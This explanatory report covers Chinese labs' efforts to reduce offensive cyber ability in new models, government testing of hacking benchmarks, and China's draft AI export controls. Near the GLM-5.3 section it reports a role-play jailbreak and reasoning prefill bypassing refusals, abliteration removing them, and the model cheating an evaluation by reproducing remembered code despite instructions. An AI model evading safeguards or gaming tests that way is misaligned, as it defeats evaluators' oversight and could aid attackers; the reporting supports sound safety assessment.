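# Chinese AI labs' cuts to offensive cyber abilities and China's proposed export ban

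## What did the three Chinese labs announce, and what do the terms mean?

In October and November 2026, three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba, released large language models that they said they had trained to be less useful for breaking into computer systems but still useful for protecting them. A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code. Current models can also operate other software and work through long tasks with little supervision, so governments and security researchers worry about what hackers could do with them. The companies made their announcements separately. Ding and Anderson covered them together in a 16 November report for the news agency Bloomberg, writing that recent models from all three had weaker offensive and stronger defensive abilities, "following a government proposal to ban such technology from being exported".

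"Following" gives an order in time, and it is easy to hear a cause in it. Ding and Anderson quoted nobody at the three companies who named the proposal as the reason. The proposal is also only that, a proposal and not a rule in force, as the news site Infobae pointed out in its summary of the Bloomberg story. The events ran as follows:

- 16 October: China's commerce and science ministries publish Announcement No. 48. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Certain AI systems for generating malicious code would fall under the outright ban.
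- 24 October: Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro. It makes the model available for download on 4 November.
- 4 November: Tencent releases Hy4 and promises a downloadable version later.
- 15 November: the period for public comments on the draft ends.
- 16 November: Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max, which users can reach only through Alibaba's own services.

Reports differ by a day on both of Moonshot's dates, probably because of time zones. On 20 November, Akin still described the Catalogue changes as proposed, but exporters of the listed technologies already have to register their exports with the commerce ministry.

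Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that investors recently valued at about $50 billion, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Tencent, in Shenzhen, runs WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion monthly users. Alibaba, an e-commerce and technology group from Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models, which are among the most downloaded in the world. Ding and Anderson also mentioned a fourth developer, Z.AI, which took a different approach with its model GLM-5.3. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it released the model for download in August.

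Each company evaluated its own model, and their claims are narrower than "weaker offence, stronger defence" suggests. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro did worse than a similar version trained without the precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that it still outperformed its predecessor, so "reduced" means lower than it would have been without the precautions, not lower than in the earlier model. Tencent's internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, which is not a claim that the risks fell. Alibaba made the most direct claim about defence. According to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026), its in-house experts concluded that Qwen4-Max had become substantially better at defence and also safer against offensive use.

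### One flaw, and what people can do with it

Suppose a public library has a website where members log in to see their loans. The address of each member's page ends in a membership number, say 1041. The site checks that a visitor has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the number in the address is the visitor's own. Anyone who logs in and changes the address to 1042 can see another member's loans.

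The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Security engineers call this type of flaw broken access control. Singh (2026) reported in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that Alibaba added security checks for this and other types of flaw to the model's training in software engineering.

To find the flaw, a person or a model reads the code behind the page and notices that nothing checks whether the number in the address belongs to the person who logged in. A tester then has to confirm the flaw, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless (another part of the program may do the check). The tester sets up a private copy of the site with two invented members, logs in as one and requests the other's page. If the page opens, the flaw is real. To repair it, a programmer adds the missing check and runs the test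 again.

To abuse it, someone writes a short script that requests every number in turn from the real site and saves the responses. That script is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to build exploits or malware (malicious software), or to break into systems. Defensive cyber capability is its ability to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities and to detect attacks.

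These two definitions overlap because the librarian's security consultant and the thief both start by finding the flaw and confirming that it is real. Their reading and testing don't show whether a repair or a theft comes next. The test on the private copy is already a small exploit with invented victims, and a few more lines of code would turn it into a real attack on the library site. Other flaws take much more work to exploit than to confirm. Showing that a damaged file crashes a program may be quick, but turning that crash into control of the computer can take a specialist weeks. A model could plausibly be good at the quick part and bad at the slow one.

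So anyone who wants a model that only defends has to decide which of these steps count as defence, and people decide differently. Alibaba counts verifying a flaw as defence, along with detecting and fixing it. Tencent also kept training on how to identify and fix flaws but left out material on testing systems for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, although many organisations pay for such tests to protect themselves. The Chinese ministries faced the same problem in their draft, because AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities help both attackers and defenders, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explained. The ministries propose to require an export licence for tools that meet certain conditions instead of banning them.

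### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights. They take up roughly 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes in a less precise format that uses half a byte each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the smaller version is too large to run on an ordinary home computer.

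An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests to it. K3.1 Pro is open-weight and Qwen4-Max is closed. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed is a change for Alibaba, which had planned a downloadable release of its previous flagship under a custom licence, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reported that the company still plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

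The largest models are too big to run on hobbyists' laptops, but many people can still use them by renting suitable machines or going through a company that has rented them. Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A firm that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement only if it takes in more than $20 million a year.

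When a maker hosts a model itself, every request passes through its computers. It can keep a record of requests, notice that a customer is probing a hospital's network, close the account, and change the rules for all users. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, because the requests go to someone else's machine, where the maker can't see them. If Moonshot took the files down, existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on. The licence would still legally bind those owners, but it would be unlikely to stop a criminal.

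The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model after release can still address it, but with open weights it has to decide what to do before uploading them.

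### Where a model gets its skills

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, a training program adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a huge, general collection of text and code. Mid-training continues this with selected material, such as code. Final tuning trains the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

Part of this later work is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a practice task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever earned points. Developers call the task and its scoring a reinforcement learning environment. One environment might contain the library site's code and award a point when the model closes the hole and members can still see their own loans. Another might contain the same code but award the point for obtaining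 member 1042's list. A lab that wants a model for defence can keep the repair task and remove the theft task.

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of training so that the model does not learn from it. All three companies said they had done some form of it. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that cyber-related content and vulnerability-research tasks had entered its mid-training data and reinforcement learning environments, and it removed them from both while keeping general coding material. Alibaba and Tencent said they kept defensive material and removed offensive material.

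Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can do it, using any data they choose.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Data filtering is meant to lower capability, which is what a model can do without restrictions. Safeguards limit what a model will do, regardless of its capability. Developers do this by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering out suspicious questions or answers, and monitoring how customers use the models.

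A model's cyber abilities and the restrictions on their use can vary independently. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July, performed significantly below the most recent leading models when testers from the American and British governments had it develop exploits. Yet its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the work, according to results published by NIST, the US standards institute. By contrast, the American company Anthropic kept the abilities of Mythos Preview, one of its most capable systems for cyber work, but let only selected organisations use it, for defence.

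Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the maker's filters and monitoring, which run on the maker's servers. The download does include refusal training, because it is part of the weights, but the new owner can remove it by fine-tuning. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* reports that security experts told the South China Morning Post that people can remove the protections built into a freely available model, and that the maker then has no control over who uses it or for what.

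This also makes test results easy to misread. A model that fails to break into a practice system may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and refuse to use it. A would-be attacker using a hosted service gets nothing either way. But once the weights are released, anyone who has them can train away the refusals and use any skill the model already had. If the model lacked the skill, they would have to find the data and computing power to teach it.

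That is the argument for working on an open model's training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach offers "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method can remove a model's risks completely. Alibaba does not have to rely on training data alone. It says Qwen4-Max is also designed to withhold answers that would help a user carry out a cyberattack. Because Alibaba runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten that protection at any time. Moonshot can do the same for customers of its own service, but not for the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

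## How good at hacking were Chinese models before the cuts?

The main official test of a Chinese model's hacking ability in the months before the cuts covered Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro later replaced. Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model. They published their results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August.

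UK AISI and CAISI (2026) compared K3 with the leading US models and with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. They relied on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and The Last Ones, which tests whether it can work its way through a simulated company network.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
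| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a complete attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

### ExploitBench

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A flaw there can let a malicious page attack the computer of anyone who opens it. Google has put several layers of protection around V8, and security researchers regard it as a hard target. According to *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Google's bounty programme offers $10,000 for the first working attack on each flaw, even though the flaws are already known.

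The model is given the flaw at the start, so a good score doesn't show that it could have found the flaw itself. The score depends on how far it gets through 16 stages. In the early stages, it reaches the flawed code and crashes the program. In later stages, it has to read and write memory that a web page should never be able to access, and then control which instructions the program runs next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

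Because partial progress earns credit, K3 could score 32% without completing a single attack. It got part of the way, and a skilled person would have had to do the rest. (Zero out of 41 doesn't prove that K3 could never do it. A model with a true success rate of 7% on flaws like these would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.)

K3's score of zero was also normal for a public model only a few months earlier. In the *ExploitBench* paper, from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to reach arbitrary code execution, and it did so on just one of the 41 flaws, only when run with OpenAI's own tools. An unreleased model succeeded on 18. By July, the leading US models averaged 20.

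### The Last Ones

The simulated network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The testers let the model into the network, and it then has to find and steal the target data on its own. In the main stages listed by TechInformed, the model first explores the network and attacks a web application, then steals passwords and uses them to move to other machines. Later it has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and tamper with the system the company uses to build its software. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all 32 steps.

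K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On average it reached step 17, which is 53% of the steps but a smaller share of the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. The gap to the US models' 28.5 is therefore probably larger than the difference in steps suggests.

K3 also completed one of its ten runs, which the average doesn't show. Four publicly available closed models had already finished the course in earlier tests, and the most reliable of them did so in six and seven runs out of ten. Attackers can often try again, so even a low success rate can be useful to them. If K3's true rate were one in ten and the attempts were independent, it would have a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. Ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, though.

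Repeated attempts would also be riskier in a real company. The simulated network had no defenders and no tools for stopping an intruder, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The network's designers had also made sure that a way through existed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

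The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not hinder it in either test. For a criminal choosing between K3 and a public American service, the practical gap was therefore smaller than the table shows, and K3 may even have been more useful.

### Why K3's overall score is uncertain

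CAISI also combines results from different benchmarks into one cyber score per model, so that it can compare models over time. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest form, with CAISI's scaling:

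odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would then have odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would rise to about 9%. (The Decoder described the 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds half the time.)

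The position of Moonshot's K3 on this scale is less certain than the other models' positions. The testers could run only some of the tests because of how K3 was hosted, and its overall score comes from ExploitBench alone. If K3 is worse at attacking browsers than at other kinds of hacking, this score makes it look weaker than it is.

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one of the long attack scenarios in its CyScenarioBench set. At the end of 2025, every model with public results had scored zero on that set. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software. Irregular thought K3 was limited more by unreliability on long tasks than by gaps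 in basic security knowledge, which is consistent with K3 completing The Last Ones in one of ten runs.

The Decoder offered a different explanation for the weak exploit results. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about building exploits. If this is right, K3's training already had a gap in hacking before Moonshot deliberately created one in K3.1 Pro's. But this explanation is a guess that relies on Kratsios's accusation, and the test results can't confirm it.

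### How many months behind?

Researchers often estimate how many months an open model lags behind closed models by finding a closed model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and found a lag of 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

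The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security training and others for someone with ten years in the field. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a network test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when new. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of them. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also rated its cyber ability equal to that of Opus 4.6.

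A year earlier, the gap was clear from test scores alone. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40% of Cybench, a set of security exercises, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

The open models were also cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that, at list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices let attackers make more attempts, although this doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

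A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability. A model four months behind can be nearly as capable as the leaders when they are improving slowly, but far less capable just after they make a large jump. In April 2026, UK AISI saw one of the largest jumps since it began testing, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that GLM-5.2's results could not show whether open models would make a similar jump. K3 had not done so by July, at least on browser exploits.

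### GLM-5.3 comes closer

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. The Axios headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared it with American AI. How close it comes depends on which hacking skill is measured and which American model it is compared with.

Z.AI's own figures show that its model GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, as Baptista and Chen reported. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.AI also ran a timed test of attack development, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. In four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66.

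GLM-5.2 had already done well at finding one common type of flaw, the kind in the library website. When the security company Semgrep tested it on such flaws, it scored about 39%, against 32 to 37% for Anthropic's Claude Code, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The score combines the share of real flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Around the same time, GLM-5.2 failed to complete any attacks on ExploitBench.

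Anthropic's researchers made the strongest case that a Chinese model had caught up at exploitation as well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On an internal Anthropic test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both scored 0%. That test had only 100 tasks, so the difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could again be chance, and GLM-5.3's lead over K3 is only weak evidence that it is better.

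The researchers also worked with the models on real software. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, in eight hours. It needed 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. These cases show what is possible with expert help, but not how often it would work or what a beginner could do.

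Anthropic competes with Z.AI and wants more regulation of AI, so its account should be read with some caution. But testers with less at stake also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months on an index that combines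 cyber benchmarks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Anthropic's finding fits these estimates. Mythos Preview dates from April, so a model that equalled it in August was about four months behind. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on Z.AI's own figures. Anthropic and the government testers both found K3 weak at building exploits, but Z.AI had a much better model a few weeks later, so K3's scores are a poor guide to what Chinese labs in general could do by the time of the cuts.

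Safeguards did little to restrict GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the released model often refused harmful requests, but a deceptive role-play prompt got past it 64% of the time, and writing the opening of its reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. After Anthropic altered the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration, the refusal rate dropped to 6%.

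Some of the scores for finding flaws may be too high because models can remember the original code, a problem that affects American models too. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on its memory of the original code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, Help Net Security reported. A model that remembers the original can spot what someone has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. UK AISI has reported cheating by models in all of its own cyber evaluations. According to the Straits Times' article, Reuters had counted at least 20 studies of deception or rule-breaking by agents powered by Chinese models by September, but had found no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators'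 control on their own.

These results cover only models from Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek. There is no comparable baseline for Alibaba or Tencent. UK AISI's posts through late November include no test of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship before Qwen4-Max, or of any Tencent model.

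## What would China's draft export rules ban, restrict and leave free?

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not freely export. The commerce and science ministries revised this list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* in the state-run Global Times. The draft of 16 October 2026 would be the next revision.

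The Catalogue covers know-how, such as designs, production processes and source code. Other lists normally cover goods. Companies may not export technologies the Catalogue classes as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it classes as restricted. They can export unlisted technologies but must register the contract, as Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue* explained when the ministries made their 2025 changes.

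The restricted class is much longer than the prohibited one. The Catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide on licences, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Other regulations explain that. Under them, an exporter needs a letter of intent before any serious negotiation or signing, and then the licence itself, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

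The ministries have used the Catalogue for different purposes. In 2020, they added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The 2025 revision added a technology for making battery materials and dropped a ban on exporting certain traditional Chinese building techniques. In recent years, most additions have concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, where China dominates world production. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the Catalogue as a store of dependencies that Beijing can use as leverage over other countries.

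### Forty additions, 23 of them in AI

Announcement No. 48 would add 23 AI entries, along with 12 technologies in solar power and five in biomedicine. By Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count, it would prohibit six of the AI entries and restrict 17. The main AI entries are as follows.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI-assisted cyberattack; AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
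| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Agents that pass set thresholds for planning, cooperation or tool use |
| Detection of AI-generated media | Systems at least 95% accurate, for protecting China's cross-border data | Systems at least 98% accurate |
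| Hardware | None | Certain AI chip and memory chip designs; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Speech and translation | None | Voice recognition of individuals and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds |

Prohibited systems for detecting AI-generated media can be less accurate than restricted ones because the prohibition depends on purpose. It covers only systems used "specifically or primarily" for the security of China's cross-border data, in National Law Review's rendering. The draft would ban exports of a 96% accurate detector made for that job, while an equally accurate one made for a television station would fall below the restricted threshold. Similarly, an agent that passes the restricted thresholds becomes prohibited if its makers intend it specifically or primarily for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure.

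According to ChinaTalk, the AI entries on frontier models, chips and clusters seem mainly to protect Chinese intellectual property, while those on training data and hacking seem mainly to protect state security. In a Q&A that IT之家 (2026) reprinted in full, the commerce ministry says the revision is routine, follows international practice and doesn't target any country. It also says most AI technology would remain free to export.

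### The entries on hacking

In its answers, the ministry names two cyber technologies. The draft rules would prohibit exports of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation" and restrict exports of "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery". Jincheng Tongda & Neal also list AI-assisted cyberattack among the prohibited subjects.

Mutation means rewriting malicious code so that it does the same work but looks different. Security software often identifies malware by known patterns, so a rewritten program may get past it. Akin's summary of the prohibited technology covers generating malicious code, "adaptive evasion" and automatically producing variants that avoid detection. In the library example, such a tool would write the script that copies members' records, detect that the library's firewall had blocked it, and keep rewriting it until a version got through.

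According to Akin, the ban applies only if the technology also meets two conditions. It must pass specified thresholds, though the firm's summary gives no figures, and it must be capable of attacking critical information infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Critical information infrastructure means the computer systems behind services such as electricity, banking and transport. The ban would presumably not cover a crude tool that works only against a badly protected library website.

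According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry justifies the ban by saying that outsiders could use such tools to attack those sensitive systems or get around national security defences. It adds that the tools could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them. That reasoning covers hackers abroad who might use a Chinese tool against China as well as those who might use it elsewhere.

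Tools for discovering vulnerabilities would need a licence only if they meet specified benchmarks, which Akin doesn't name. The level at which the ministries set these benchmarks matters a good deal, because Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 are already strong at finding flaws.

The ministries' draft therefore separates attack from the search for flaws, much as the three labs did. This distinction is no easier to apply in law than in training. For example, a tool might write short exploits to confirm flaws. The thresholds and definitions in the final text will determine whether that counts as assisting discovery, which would need a licence, or assisting cyberattack, which would be banned.

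### When a large model would need a licence

For most large models, the relevant entry is a different one, unrelated to hacking. It restricts the "core technology" of any large model that passes at least one of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), the underlying source code, the architecture design, and methods for making training and everyday use more efficient. A company could therefore need a licence to send a foreign partner its training code, even if it kept the weights in China.

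The first test is training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk traces the number to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and California uses it in its AI law, SB 53. The test would cover almost no Chinese models at present. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold as of 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

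Chinese labs stay below this number partly because they have fewer advanced chips, and partly because of how they build their models. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters here are the same as weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total, 95 billion of them active. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the rule gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters had been active, training on the same text would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold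 with 95 billion active parameters.

The second test makes up for this by counting every parameter, active or not, and it covers models with at least 2 trillion. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's data, lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet it: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.AI, Meituan and Xiaomi had released nothing that large by 20 October, but all had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and their next ones could well reach 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

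Developers also choose a model's size. A lab that wanted to avoid the licence could build a model of 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer, but the model could still meet the third test, which is a place in the global top ten at the time of export.

The top-ten criterion is the vaguest of the three. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream domestic and foreign testing organizations and large-scale industrial platforms", in ChinaTalk's translation, but names no specific ranking. Rankings may cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other things, and ChinaTalk concludes that a top-ten place in any one of these could be enough. A cheap model of middling ability could qualify because many people use it, and a model could in principle need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest.

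A model's ranking can also change after a contract is signed. Suppose a Chinese company agrees in March to deliver a model ranked fourteenth on every list to a bank in Brazil. If the model has risen to ninth on one list by the delivery date in May, the company needs a licence. A model can also fall far enough that it no longer needs one, and most models probably will as newer ones overtake them.

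The draft would also restrict models that provide services after training on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. It would prohibit those trained on "core data", a more sensitive class. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat training on important data and having at least 2 trillion parameters as separate grounds for restriction, so a very large model would need a licence even if its developer had never used important data. The Straits Times combined the two entries when it reported that the draft would restrict models that meet both conditions.

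One exception to the important-data entry covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. Another applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, as long as the model has the necessary security measures, doesn't reproduce the data in its answers and doesn't substantially improve research on core technologies in the field concerned. For a model trained on 35 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 35 billion tokens, or the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of books. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model that qualifies for one of these exceptions can still fall under the tests for size, compute or rank.

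### How a restricted model could reach users abroad

A restricted model doesn't always need a licence. The ministry says this depends mainly on whether the technology itself leaves China. When a foreign customer sends questions to a model in Shanghai, the customer receives answers, but the weights stay in Shanghai.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
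| Through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets the customer's software send requests) | Outside the large-model controls |
| As a "lightweight" version on the user's own device | Outside the large-model controls |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Published for anyone to download | Export; automatic licence proposed |
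| Delivered to a foreign customer or another company's cloud | Export; ordinary licence |
| Passed on after the technology has become public | Outside the controls |

In trade law, an automatic licence is one that officials grant to anyone who files the right papers. The ministry calls this 即报即出, roughly "file and go". It offers the same easing for joint research that uses foreign resources, for having chips made abroad and for work on international standards, and promises further help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to National Law Review, how companies would apply and exactly who would qualify are still to be defined.

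A company's name for its product doesn't determine which row applies. If a Chinese developer copies a restricted model to a data centre in Frankfurt and sells access from there, it needs a licence because the weights have left China, even though customers see only an ordinary online service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that a customer who may run the model on its own machines has received the technology, even if the contract leaves every patent and copyright with the Chinese side. The firm adds that a developer could export controlled technology alongside a permitted service, for instance by sending model files or technical documents to help a customer set it up.

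The exemption for lightweight versions is hard to apply because the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight". It surely covers a small model that runs on a phone and surely excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro, even in compressed form. Many models that companies run on a single powerful workstation fall somewhere in between.

The exclusion for public technology is simpler and could have large effects, because it makes publishing a model's weights the easier way to get it onto foreign clouds. Z.AI, for example, offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times. If Z.AI had a restricted model and wanted to place an unpublished copy there, it would need an ordinary licence. If it first published the weights under an automatic licence, the technology would be public, and Amazon could host it without further permission from Beijing.

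### Could the ban reach a general-purpose model?

No entry in the draft prohibits exporting large models merely because they can hack. Whether the entry on malicious code could cover such a model depends on how officials interpret it. The Bloomberg report that linked the labs' cuts to the draft described it more broadly, as a proposal to ban the export of "such technology", meaning AI with offensive abilities.

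The wording Akin reports could be read broadly. The test is whether a technology is "capable of" attacking sensitive systems, and a strong general model may be. A model that can build a working browser attack, as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's tests, can presumably also write malware and change it when security software blocks it. If the thresholds are benchmark scores, a general model could meet them without its developer intending it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to compare a product's actual functions, performance and intended use with each entry, rather than rely on its name or internal label.

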